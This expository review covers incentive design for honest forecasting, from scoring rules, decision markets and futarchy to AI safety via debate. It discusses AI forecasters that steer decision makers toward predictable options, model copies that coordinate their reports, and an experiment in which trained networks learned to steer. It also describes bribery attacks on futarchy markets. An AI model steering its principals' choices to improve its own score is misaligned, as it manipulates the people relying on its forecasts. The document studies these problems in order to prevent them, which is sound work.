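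To ensure that traders report honestly, a decision market must give every option some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, two traders who disagree only about that option expect the same earnings from any given report. The same report is then best for both, so at least one of them is not being honest. There are exceptions with a single forecaster, but Chen and colleagues think they are unlikely to be useful.

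The owner can make the chance of the worse repair as small as she likes, but not zero. If an option has one chance in a thousand, she must multiply the score by a thousand when it comes up. She must also be willing to carry out whichever option comes up. Few people would carry out a disastrous option because it was chosen at random, and a forecaster who knows this can safely lie about which options are disastrous. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, the preprint of the 2025 paper, adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. An AI model would also need a huge amount of training data to learn from options that almost never come up.

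Another solution is to give up symmetry and pay the forecaster more when things go well. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) analyse contracts in which the expert picks the option and earns a share of the principal's utility, a numerical measure of how much the principal values the outcome. The owner can also use this approach to get an honest forecast. Suppose she pays Ada by the Brier rule and adds a bonus of 1 if the bridge lasts. If Ada believes the bridge will last with probability *q* and says so, she expects −*q*(1 − *q*) + *q* = *q*², which is 0.25 for bracing and 0.06 for patching. If she understates bracing's chances and the owner patches instead, her expected pay now falls by 0.19. Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule of this general kind exists for anyone who maximizes expected value, and for some other preferences.

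The drawback is that the owner has to put a number on the outcome, which is easy for profit but hard for most other things people care about. In *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a longer account of the research, Hudson argues that someone who could write down everything they wanted from an AI system would already have solved much of the problem of making such systems safe. If the owner instead decides afterwards how good the outcome was, the expert can gain by bribing or threatening them.

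### Paying for the difference

Hudson's own solution keeps the scoring rule symmetric, always takes the best-looking option, and adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of the others:

*S*ᵢ = *s*(*p*ᵢ) − [sum of *s*(*p*ⱼ) over the other forecasters] ÷ (*n* − 1).

Here *s* is a symmetric, strictly proper score for the option the owner took, *p*ᵢ is forecaster *i*'s forecast for that option, and *n* is the number of forecasters. With two forecasters, each receives their own score minus the other's, so the payments add up to zero. The owner can add a fixed fee for taking part without changing the incentives.

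The owner also needs a way to choose when the forecasts disagree. Under Hudson's *optimistic-max* rule, she judges each option by its most favourable forecast and picks the one that comes out best. The table shows how Ada does alone and against Ben, who knows the same facts and reports them honestly.

| Ada's report for bracing and patching | Ada alone | Ada against an honest Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | Bracing, −0.69 | Bracing, 0 |
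| 20% and 25% | Patching, −0.56 | Bracing, −0.22 |
| 50% and 51% | Patching, −0.70 | Patching, −0.14 |

Ada's old lie no longer changes the repair, because the owner uses Ben's 50% forecast for bracing. Ada's 20% is now scored on the outcome of bracing, and it averages −0.92 against Ben's −0.69. She can still get the owner to patch the bridge by claiming that patching has a 51% chance, but then that claim is scored on the outcome, and Ben's 25% scores better on average. Even if the false claim didn't lower her score, she would gain nothing from steering the owner to patch, because patching makes forecasting easier for both of them and the owner subtracts one score from the other.

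So both forecasters being honest is an equilibrium. Hudson's main theorem is that the owner takes the best option in every equilibrium, not just this one. The proof for two forecasters is as follows.

1. In equilibrium, both expect to earn exactly zero. Either could make sure of zero by giving the same report as the other, since their scores would then be equal whatever the owner did. So neither settles for less, and because the payments add up to zero, neither can have more.
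2. Nobody makes any option look better than the best option really is. Suppose somebody does. The owner then takes an option because of an inflated forecast, say Ben's. Ada can report the truth about that option without changing the choice, because the owner is going by Ben's figure. Her forecast is right and his is wrong, so she expects to earn more than zero, which is impossible in equilibrium.
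3. Nobody makes the best option look worse than it is. Suppose Ben does. If Ada tells the truth about it, no other option looks better, so the owner takes it. Ben's forecast is wrong, and again Ada expects more than zero.

Both must therefore be honest about the best option, and the owner takes it. For example, if Ada and Ben both reported 20% for bracing, the owner would patch the bridge and each forecaster would earn zero. But either could expect to earn 0.22 by reporting 50% instead. The theorem allows some false forecasts about options not chosen, since those forecasts don't affect anyone's pay.

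### Conflicting forecasts and long lists

An owner who hears 50% from one surveyor and 20% from another may not want to ignore the second forecast. Hudson shows that the owner can average the forecasts instead if there are only two forecasters and the owner's preferences satisfy independence, a standard condition that holds for anyone who maximizes expected utility.

With three or more forecasters, averaging can fail. Suppose the true chances are 80% for bracing and 60% for patching, but all three forecasters report zero for bracing and 60% for patching. The owner patches the bridge. The most one forecaster can do to change that decision is report 100% for bracing and zero for patching, which makes the averages 33% and 40%. The owner still patches the bridge, so no forecaster has a reason to change their report alone, and these reports are an equilibrium.

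Two of the three forecasters could overturn this outcome by acting together. The owner can also prevent it by picking one forecaster at random and taking the option that forecaster rates highest, instead of averaging the forecasts. A forecaster who switched to the honest 80% and 60% would then be picked one time in three. When that happened, the owner would brace the bridge, and the honest forecaster would profit from the others' mistake about bracing.

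The options need to be specific. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what they would order at each. A forecaster can then influence the order, for instance by predicting that the diner won't enjoy the meal, which leads the diner to order something cheap. Listing every dish makes the list very long, but the diner can divide it in half, ask how lunch would turn out if they chose from each half, and repeat with the better half. About ten comparisons are enough for a thousand dishes. Hudson proves that forecasters still have an incentive to be honest at each step, even though earlier forecasts influence later ones.

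### Only zero-sum rules

Hudson also proves a converse. If a symmetric scoring rule, paired with some way of choosing, is quasi-strictly proper, then the scoring rule must be zero-sum. This requires an extra condition, because changing the scores a zero-sum rule gives to reports that nobody makes in equilibrium can leave the equilibrium intact. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* therefore adds the condition that forecasters strictly prefer to be honest about whichever option the owner takes. The 2025 paper includes this condition in its definition of propriety. It also allows each forecaster's score to include an extra term that depends only on the others' reports, so the total need not be exactly zero. But every rule that works has to subtract the others' average score.

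Hudson infers from this that incentives for honesty are "unlikely to arise accidentally or by default" in AI systems. The theorem supports this inference if it concerns incentives that guarantee honesty whatever the true probabilities are. A forecaster may still have no reason to lie without such a guarantee. For example, if bracing gave the bridge a 90% chance of lasting, it would be both the better repair and the more predictable one, and Ada would recommend it under the ordinary logarithmic rule. The theorem also doesn't cover asymmetric rules, such as the bonus for a bridge that lasts.

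The incentive to steer matters only if the forecaster responds to it, and it isn't obvious that an AI model trained on past events would. Its forecasts had no effect on those events, so steering could not have improved its score. Hudson describes several ways steering could arise anyway. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might keep using the models that score best, whatever the reason for their success. A model trained only on history might also carry over a general aim of scoring well to events that its forecasts do affect.

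### When the forecasters know different things

The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The second forecaster therefore serves only to keep the first one honest, whereas people usually consult a second expert because that expert may know something the first does not.

*Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* explains what happens when one forecaster knows nothing. Suppose Ben reports 50% for every repair on every bridge, and the owner averages the forecasts. Ben's expected score is −0.69 whatever the owner does, so subtracting it from Ada's score doesn't cancel her gain from steering the decision. If Ada is honest, the averages are 50% for bracing and 37.5% for patching, the owner chooses bracing, and Ada's expected score after the subtraction is zero. If she reports 20% for bracing, its average falls to 35%, the owner chooses patching, and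 her expected score rises to 0.13. The optimistic rule does no better, since Ben's 50% makes both repairs look equally good.

Even when Ada and Ben are both well informed but have different information, Ada's best report may not be what she believes when the owner asks. Ada is scored only on the option the owner chooses, so her best forecast for bracing is her estimate of its chances given that the owner has chosen it. That choice depends partly on Ben's report, and so on what Ben knows. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would work when forecasters have private information, and now doubts that one exists.

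Hudson conjectures that some joint scoring rule could lead forecasters who repeatedly publish their predictions to converge on the beliefs they would hold if they pooled their information. The difficulty is that forecasters may bluff, as traders may in a prediction market where they can trade more than once.

With AI forecasters, the owner could use two copies of the same model, which would have the same beliefs. But each copy must assume that it controls only its own report. If it reasons that the other copy's report will always match its own, it will expect the scores to cancel out and have no reason to prefer the truth. Hudson regards preventing this reasoning as an unsolved problem. Different models of similar ability might also have beliefs so similar that steering the decision wouldn't be worthwhile, but Hudson would not rely on this for very powerful models.

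An owner who can put a value on the outcome has an alternative that does not require shared beliefs. She can ask Ada to recommend a repair and pay her a share of the bridge's eventual value. She can then ask Ben to forecast how that repair will turn out and pay him by an ordinary scoring rule. Ben has no reason to lie, because his forecast comes after the recommendation and can't change it. The advantage of Hudson's rule is that she never has to value the outcome, but she does have to compare forecasts of everything that might happen under each option, which may be harder when a decision has many consequences.

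### A stake in the decision

Experts often care about what the decision maker does. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies a lone expert who has preferences over the decision. The remedy is to compensate the expert for any loss the decision causes them, which requires the decision maker to know how large that loss is.

Joint scoring protects only partly against such interests. Suppose the owner pays $100 per unit of score, Ben is honest, and a contractor promises Ada a bribe if the owner patches the bridge. Under the optimistic rule, Ada has to claim slightly more than 50% for patching to collect it. That claim costs her about $13 on average, so she gains by taking any larger bribe.

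If the owner averages the forecasts, the lie is far cheaper. Ada can report 1% for bracing and 27% for patching. The averages are then 25.5% and 26%, so the owner patches the bridge and Ada's large lie, about bracing, is never tested. Her small lie, about patching, costs her about 10 cents. Averaging here lets one expert veto the better repair at almost no cost, even though it seems the more natural way to treat two experts.

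Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, treats joint scoring as one possible component of a larger system for paying advisers, and gives a general condition under which advice stays honest:

γ > *D* + 2*L*ε.

Here γ is what an adviser loses by departing from honesty, and *D* is the most they can gain from the decision. The remaining term covers the risk that an adviser's own report influences the assessment that determines their pay. In that term, ε measures how far the report can shift the assessment, and *L* measures how strongly the payment depends on the assessment. If the owner waits ten years to see whether the bridge is standing, ε is zero, and she can outbid any fixed bribe by increasing the payments. If she instead asks an AI model whether the repair was a success, and the model's input includes Ada's report, ε may be well above zero. Increasing the payments raises γ and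 *L* in proportion, so if 2*L*ε is larger than γ, no amount of money will make the condition hold.

Under a zero-sum rule, a forecaster who can act on the world can also win by making their own forecast come true at the others' expense. A reader of Hudson's account gave the example of a forecaster who bribes the favourite in an election to drop out and then bets on someone else. Making events more or less predictable for everyone brings no such advantage. Hudson agreed, and replied that a predictive model can by default only make predictions. That is no longer true once someone gives the model tools for acting on its own.

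## Limits on misstating the options that are not chosen

Hudson's theorem leaves Ada and Ben some freedom to misdescribe the repairs that the owner turns down. This is harmless if the owner only wants to know which repair to make, but some decision makers need the other forecasts too. Hudson's example is a developer who trains an AI model to propose actions and wants to grade every proposal by its predicted outcome, even though the model can carry out only one.

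These forecasts can't be arbitrarily false, however. A bad enough forecast gives the other surveyor a reason to get the rejected repair chosen.

### How far a forecast can stray

Suppose bracing gives the bridge a 60% chance of lasting and patching gives it 30%. Both surveyors know this, and the owner judges each repair by its most favourable forecast. In equilibrium both report 60% for bracing, but Ben has some freedom in what he reports for patching.

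He can't go above 60%. The owner would then patch the bridge, and Ada would beat him by reporting 30%.

He can't go too low either, at least under the logarithmic rule. Say he reports 2%. Ada can report 61%, which makes the owner patch the bridge and puts both forecasts to the test. Ada's expected score is −0.81 and Ben's is −1.19, so she gains 0.38. Both forecasts are wrong, but his is worse. Since Ada needs to go only slightly past 60%, Ben is safe as long as his forecast *x* scores at least as well as 60% would:

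0.3 ln *x* + 0.7 ln(1 − *x*) ≥ 0.3 ln 0.6 + 0.7 ln 0.4 = −0.795.

This holds for any *x* from about 9% to 60%. Under the Brier rule, the condition is (*x* − 0.3)² ≤ (0.6 − 0.3)², which holds for any *x* from 0% to 60%. Ben can therefore understate patching's chance by as much as bracing's chance exceeds it. The table gives the range of safe forecasts for patching when bracing's true chance is 60%.

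| True chance with patching | Logarithmic rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% to 60% | 50% to 60% |
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 30% | 9% to 60% | 0% to 60% |
| 10% | 0.02% to 60% | 0% to 60% |

The limit is therefore tight only for alternatives that are nearly as good as the best option. The owner learns little from it about how bad a poor repair would be. The limit is also looser with more forecasters, because Ada's payment then depends on the average score of her rivals. If there are three surveyors and two are honest, the third can report a chance as low as about 4% for a repair whose true chance is 30%.

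Averaging Ada's and Ben's forecasts prevents some of these misstatements, for the same reason that it made bribery cheap: either surveyor can stop the owner from choosing bracing by giving it a low forecast, which will then never be tested. Suppose patching's true chance is 50% and Ben misstates it. Ada can report zero for bracing and 50%, or a little more, for patching. The owner then patches the bridge and Ada profits, so only the honest 50% is safe for Ben. The surveyors can still lie about alternatives whose chances are far below bracing's.

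### Making the other forecasts count

Chen and colleagues' lottery had to include every option, even those nobody would want to carry out. Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters and a zero-sum rule, the owner can limit the lottery to options she would accept if she knew the truth. For example, she might brace the bridge 95% of the time, patch it 5% of the time, and never leave it as it is. Ada and Ben are then honest about bracing and patching in every equilibrium. They can still misstate the risk of doing nothing, as long as the owner can tell that doing nothing is unacceptable.

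A better forecast for a repair must not remove it from the draw, and a worse one must not remove the others. If a repair stays out of the draw, changing its forecast must not affect the odds of the rest. Under these conditions, each surveyor expects exactly zero from every repair in the draw, so nobody can offset a loss on one with a gain on another. Chen and colleagues' rule scales up the payment for unlikely options, but Hudson's does not, so the incentive to be honest about a repair shrinks with its chance of being chosen. A lie about a repair with a 5% chance costs a twentieth of what it would cost if the owner were certain to choose that repair.

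The owner can also get honest reports without a lottery, by making a repair the surveyors disagree about, or the one they rate highest if they agree about everything. Hudson proves that complete honesty is then the only equilibrium. Suppose Ada and Ben agree about every repair, but both report 10% for patching when the truth is 30%. If Ada switches to 30%, patching becomes the only repair they disagree about, so the owner patches the bridge and Ada wins. If they already disagree about the repair the owner chooses, one of them can also do better. A surveyor who expects to lose can copy the other's whole report and expect a score of zero. If neither expects to lose, both are wrong about that repair, and either can win by reporting the truth about it and copying the other's forecasts for the rest.

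This works only if the surveyors know the exact probabilities. Suppose their honest estimates differ slightly: Ada gives 60% for bracing and 30% for patching, while Ben gives 61% and 29%. Because they disagree about both, the owner might make either repair, regardless of which is better. The optimistic rule would still choose bracing. The owner could ignore differences of a point or two, but experts with different information often disagree by much more.

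If there are very many options, the owner may prefer to skip most of the forecasts. She can use the halving search from the diner example, or a shortcut of Hudson's that takes a single comparison. In the shortcut, she asks a separate forecaster, paid only for accuracy, which option she will choose. She then has the competing forecasters compare that option with all the others as a group. The comparison confirms the option only if it is the best one, so the separate forecaster must name the best option to be right. Neither method gives her a reliable account of the options she rejects.

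### A test with trained models

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually took the actions that looked best, but had some chance of taking any action. The training method rewarded each model for any gain in score that came from influencing the decision, so without zero-sum scoring, training would encourage a model to influence it.

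Hudson compared three ways of training:

- **Ordinary training** rewarded a model for its own score.
- **Exact zero-sum training** subtracted the score of a frozen copy that made identical forecasts.
- **Two-forecast zero-sum training** randomly switched off parts of one model to get two different forecasts, then scored each against the other.

Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the action taken, because the models steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. At that point the decision maker's utility stopped improving, while utility and accuracy kept rising under both kinds of zero-sum training. Hudson explains that steering reinforces itself, because the worse a model's forecast for an action, the more the model gains from steering the decision maker away from it, and so the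 less it learns about that action.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Exact zero-sum training reduced the steering about as well as removing the reward for it. Using two different forecasts worked faster and raised the decision maker's utility further. Hudson suggests that when the forecasts differ slightly, the more accurate one gains if the decision maker takes the neglected action, which allows training to progress again.

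The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier rule, added more forecasters or first trained the models on past events. They support the claim that learning can lead to honest forecasts, at least in a very simple setting. But the decision maker gave every action some chance of being chosen, so the main experiment did not test whether models stay honest about options that are never chosen. Hudson came closer to testing this with a decision maker who took only actions with above-median expected utility, which made no major difference to the results.

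### Markets that refund bets

Decision markets that refund bets on rejected options give traders the same freedom. Ethereum (2014) illustrates this with *futarchy*, Hanson's proposal that governments adopt whichever policies markets expect to do most for an agreed measure of welfare. Traders price a token that will pay $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP in ten years. Over two weeks, it averages $24.94 in a market that counts only if the government bails out the banks, and $26.20 in one that counts only if it doesn't. The government does not bail out the banks, and the first market reverses all its trades. A trader who was sure that the bailout would have led to a GDP of $26 trillion earns nothing from betting on it.

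If the market uses a scoring rule, the lower limit is the same as in Hudson's scheme: the last trader gains by pushing a rejected option past the best one only if the old price was even further from the truth. But the upper limit disappears. Under Hudson's rule, Ada can correct an inflated forecast of Ben's without changing the repair. In a market, her correction replaces the old price and can change the decision, which leaves her with only a refund. Like the trader in Chen and colleagues' solar example, she then gains by understating the better option as well.

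MetaDAO, a system on the Solana blockchain, uses such markets to govern projects with their own digital token. Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* describes how the refund works. A vault splits each digital dollar and project token a trader deposits into a "pass" version and a "fail" version. Pass tokens trade for pass dollars, and fail tokens trade for fail dollars. If the proposal passes, the pass versions turn back into ordinary dollars and tokens, and the system destroys the fail versions. Anyone who traded only in the fail market therefore ends up with what they put in. According to Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, the decision depends on prices averaged over the trading period, and in its example the threshold for passing is 3%.

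These markets are used to make real decisions. Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* reports that one led to some of MetaDAO's tokens being destroyed against the team's wishes, and that another led to a fund called mtnCapital closing and returning its holders' money. It is hard to tell whether the prices were right, because nobody can observe what a token would have been worth if the decision had gone the other way.

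### Effects or correlations

Refunds also affect what an honest price means. A trader who gets her money back unless a policy goes ahead should ask what the world will be like if it does, and the decision to go ahead may be evidence about that. For example, a board's decision to fire its chief executive may be a sign that the company is in trouble, so the price in the "fired" market could be low even if firing the executive would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the blogger Anders_H, made this objection to futarchy, and the objection became the subject of a wider dispute in 2025 and 2026.

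*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a June 2025 blog post by Dynomight, gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher market price, pay $1 for heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for coin B if they might learn which kind it is before the market closes. They win if it always lands heads, and they get their money back if it always lands tails, because coin A will be flipped instead.

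Dynomight also proved that no change to the payments can fix this as long as the market refunds bets when the final price is below some threshold. Two traders may agree about every case in which bets count but disagree about the rest. Any payment formula then gives them the same expected payoff, so it can't get them to bid differently. Hudson's forecasters can misstate rejected options for the same reason.

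A reader of the post replied that the bias affects only options that are unlikely to win. Suppose a market chooses a cancer treatment, and amputating the left leg would help only if certain scans come back a particular way. Traders can safely overpay for the amputation contract while they expect a refund, but they will sell if their own buying is about to make the market choose amputation. On this view, the prices of rejected options are unreliable, but the market still picks the best option. This is right if traders learn nothing more before the decision, but it can fail if they might learn more, as Dynomight's coins show.

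A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran the coin example as a live market and arranged to reveal coin B's type 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders soon pushed coin B to about 90%. This confirmed Dynomight's prediction about the price but did not lead to a bad decision, because everyone knew coin B's type by the close. The market could then flip coin B if it always landed heads and coin A if not, which gives heads 84% of the time.

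In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replied that the bias arises only when traders set a price, then new information comes out, and then someone makes the decision. Dynomight had already described a version in which the market might close without warning before the reveal. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes and a 1-in-30 chance that the organisers reveal coin B's type. Coin B should then trade at about 74 cents, so if the market closes first, coin B is chosen even though it is the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but coin B would still trade above coin A if its chance of being the heads coin were only 43%.

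Hanson agrees that these prices mislead, and suggests holding a new market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also recommends letting the market decide, or letting the decision makers trade so that the price reflects what they know. The organisation should take prices from a short period announced in advance, and pay extra for information just before that period begins.

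MetaDAO's averaging makes this advice hard to follow, because an average over days includes prices from before the latest news. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* shows how someone could exploit such a delay. In its example, a proposer asks a project for $600,000 for an advertising campaign. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if a major exchange takes part, which has a 20% chance of happening, and $100,000 otherwise, so the project loses $280,000 on average. If traders expect to learn during the trading period whether the exchange has joined, they know that the proposal will mostly pass when it has, so they price the pass token higher. The proposal can then pass even if the exchange has not joined.

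Refunds also make it cheaper to buy a decision. In another example from the same post, a proposer asks for $1 million for useless work and holds the pass token's price at $1.02 by buying, when the token is worth $0.98. If other traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the proposer loses $400,000 on the tokens but still gains $600,000 overall. If the proposal fails, the market refunds the purchases. One commenter thought the threat was mostly theoretical, because traders would take such a payment as a sign of more to come. The commenter would value a project 5 to 10% lower after a proposal that took only 1 or 2% of its value, and heavier selling would make it more expensive to hold up the price.

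*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further and argues that traders' own beliefs can create the bias. Its example is a giant bronze bull that a city builds as a monument to prosperity. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, national income will be 100 in good times and 80 in bad, and the statue costs 1. If the market approves the statue 60% of the time in good times and 40% in bad times, expected income is 91 if it approves and 88 if it does not. The market therefore favours the statue, even though it is a waste of money.

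The essay's model assumes this link between approval and good times without showing how trading would produce it. If the final prices already reflect everything traders know and alone determine the decision, then traders learn nothing new about the economy from approval. The argument is stronger when the decision depends on older prices or on information that traders lack. The essay also concedes that futarchy may suit cryptocurrency projects, where a token's value depends largely on market sentiment and a show of confidence may raise it.

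Critics and supporters also disagree about how much randomness would help. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would accept. The essay argues that making 5% of decisions at random weakens a misleading correlation by only 5%, because most bets still depend on ordinary decisions. Bets could instead count only when the decision was random, and be refunded otherwise. The essay argues that traders would still price in the link between prices and decisions. This seems mistaken, because traders can't profit from knowing about that link if their bets count only when the decision is random.

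Its objection about money is more serious. If bets count 1% of the time and officials otherwise follow the higher price 80% of the time, a bad contractor could put up about 158 times the value of a contract to distort the market and still break even on average. Honest traders would rarely earn anything by trading against the contractor. Chen and colleagues' method of scaling up payments would restore honest traders' expected profit but require them to put down much larger deposits.

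Scott Alexander proposed a different remedy in *Mantic Monday* in January 2026. In his example, Democratic policies would produce 3 points more growth than Republican ones, and there is a 25% chance of an oil discovery that would boost both growth and the Republicans' chances of winning. Ordinary conditional markets would show a gap of only 1.4 points between the parties. Alexander would add a second pair of markets on what the first pair's prices will be the day before the election. Traders will know by then whether there is oil, and the second pair pays out no matter which party wins, so it shows the full 3-point gap. It can't correct for anything that influences voters but is still unknown to traders on that day.

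There is little evidence from real organisations. In the mid-2000s Ford ran markets on whether customers would like certain car features, conditional on Ford testing them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that middle and lower prices were far too optimistic. The bronze-bull essay suggests that traders treated a decision to test a feature as evidence that customers would like it. But Ford had never shown some of these features to customers and may have cancelled the bets on them, which would have left traders little reason to correct the prices. On Manifold, traders used decision markets to choose moves in a rock-paper-scissors match against one opponent and won 4–3. This is weak evidence, because random play would win half the time. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson (2026) dates his first post on decision markets to April 1996 and writes that organisations have begun to try them only in the last few years.

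## Two debaters before a judge

When no event will settle a question, the bridge owner can let two people argue about it and pay whichever one convinces a judge. Courts have long worked this way, and well before anyone proposed the method for AI, economists were studying when it brings out the truth.

### Rivals who can hide facts but not forge them

Suppose the bridge is for sale. The seller wants it to look sound, the buyer wants it to look dangerous, and both have all the inspection records. Each can show the judge a record or withhold it, but neither can forge one. Every relevant record helps one of them, who will show it, so the judge sees everything that matters. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) analysed this kind of competition in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states their result in general form, which is that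 if, whatever the facts are, some party wants them known, full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

A judge can sometimes learn the truth from a single informed party. If the seller leaves out the load test, a judge who knows the test took place can assume it went badly, so a seller whose test went fairly well will show it. But the judge has to know which records exist and what the seller wants. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests reduces or removes the need for this knowledge, which helps an owner who knows little about bridges.

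Competition can also suppress information. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two firms sell rival drugs, each with a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only a drug that will probably work well. Each firm can publish a test that tells every patient whether its own drug will work for them. If both publish, each sells to 34% of patients, and if neither does, each sells to 25%. But a firm that publishes alone sells to only 20% while its rival sells to 40%, because patients in the first group buy the rival drug when they learn that the tested one won't work for them. Each firm therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing.

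The problem goes away if each firm can also publish tests of the other's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that unless each party can reveal as much on its own as all of them can together, competition can leave people less informed than collusion would. Another difficulty arises when a party may have no evidence, the case studied in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026). A judge can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding a bad test or never ran one, so silence no longer reveals a bad test.

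Even so, hearing two partisans can be better than investigating. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) finds that an arbitrator does better by hearing both sides than by investigating alone, when the investigation would on average leave the arbitrator as well informed as the two parties. This is because an arbitrator who hears both sides can put the burden of proof on one of them and rule against that side if it produces no evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica also describe a 1999 result of Dewatripont and Tirole's that when evidence is costly to gather, hiring two opposed advocates produces more information than hiring one neutral investigator, or else costs less.

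If debaters can say anything without penalty, a judge may do best to ignore them. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that in its model of zero-sum debate, the judge is exactly as likely to be wrong as with no debate. It compares this outcome to what economists call a *babbling equilibrium*, a kind of uninformative equilibrium.

### The debate game

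An AI model can say anything, so a debate between AI models needs some other reason for the truth to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed such debates as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The game has four steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
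4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner.

The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning. After training, a model can answer the question without holding a debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether this is true in any particular setting. If it is, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, and that models can find such an equilibrium by playing against copies of themselves. They therefore hope for all three conditions that truth-telling by default requires: there is an equilibrium, every equilibrium is honest, and learning leads to one.

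In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and gives up. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska.

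The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every argument for and against each place. Because each chooses the strongest available reply at every point, the result is also evidence about the lines they didn't follow. Similarly, a novice at Go can tell which of two professionals is probably better by watching one game and counting the score.

### Large questions and limited judges

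To show how much a debate could settle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can check a proof or add long numbers, but it can't search through exponentially many possibilities.

Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a debater gives it a solution to check, it can also answer those in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If Ada makes a move and Ben replies, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, this condition holds?", because Ada will look for a good *x* and Ben will look for a *y* that defeats it. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the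 question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The proof uses the standard theorem that any problem in PSPACE can be restated as a chain of "there is" and "for every" choices followed by a condition that is easy to check. Ada makes the "there is" choices, Ben makes the "for every" choices, and the judge checks the condition. Ada can win whatever Ben does if the statement is true, and otherwise Ben can win whatever Ada does.

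Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Ada claims that there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are 6. She also has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 7. At least one figure is therefore wrong, and Ben picks a half where her figure is wrong. Ada then splits that half the same way, and they continue until only one number is in dispute.

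| Range in dispute | Ada's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to check that 15 is not prime. Narrowing sixteen numbers down to one takes four splits, and narrowing down 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take a hundred, so the judge can settle a dispute about a count that is far too long for it to do itself. If Ada had told the truth at the start, Ben would have had no wrong figure to pick.

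Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. The debaters need to know the right count for every range, which could take an enormous amount of computation. The judge must also be able to check the fact the debate ends on. Two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. The algorithm never makes a mistake within its limits, whereas a person might accept a false statement at any step.

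### Debates about features

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the 2018 proposal did not analyse the game formally. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a model simple enough to solve. They took the idea from an experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which debaters argued about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels. With six pixels, the debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59% to 89%.

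In the model, a world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. For a bridge, one feature might be the condition of a joint, with 1 for sound and 0 for cracked. The debaters answer a question, such as whether the bridge is safe, whose true answer is also a number between 0 and 1 and depends on the features. Both debaters know every feature. They state their answers at the same time, a coin toss decides who speaks first, and they take turns until each has revealed *N* features. Kovařík and Carey assume that neither debater lies about a feature, because the other could point out the lie and the judge could check it.

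The judge knows how likely each world is at the start. After the debate, the judge's estimate *e* is the average value of the quantity over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by how likely they are. This judge is naive in one respect, treating the features as if the debaters had picked them at random. If Ada answers *a* and Ben answers *b*, Ada receives

|*e* − *b*| − |*e* − *a*|

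and Ben loses the same amount. For example, if Ada says 0.9, Ben says 0.4 and the estimate ends at 0.8, Ada receives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

Whoever gave the higher answer tries to raise the estimate, and the other tries to lower it. Speaking last is an advantage, since nobody can respond. Let *L* be the final estimate if both argue as well as possible and the debater who wants it low speaks last, and let *H* be the final estimate if the one who wants it high speaks last. Kovařík and Carey show that Ada's average payoff over the two speaking orders is

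½ *d*(*b*) − ½ *d*(*a*),

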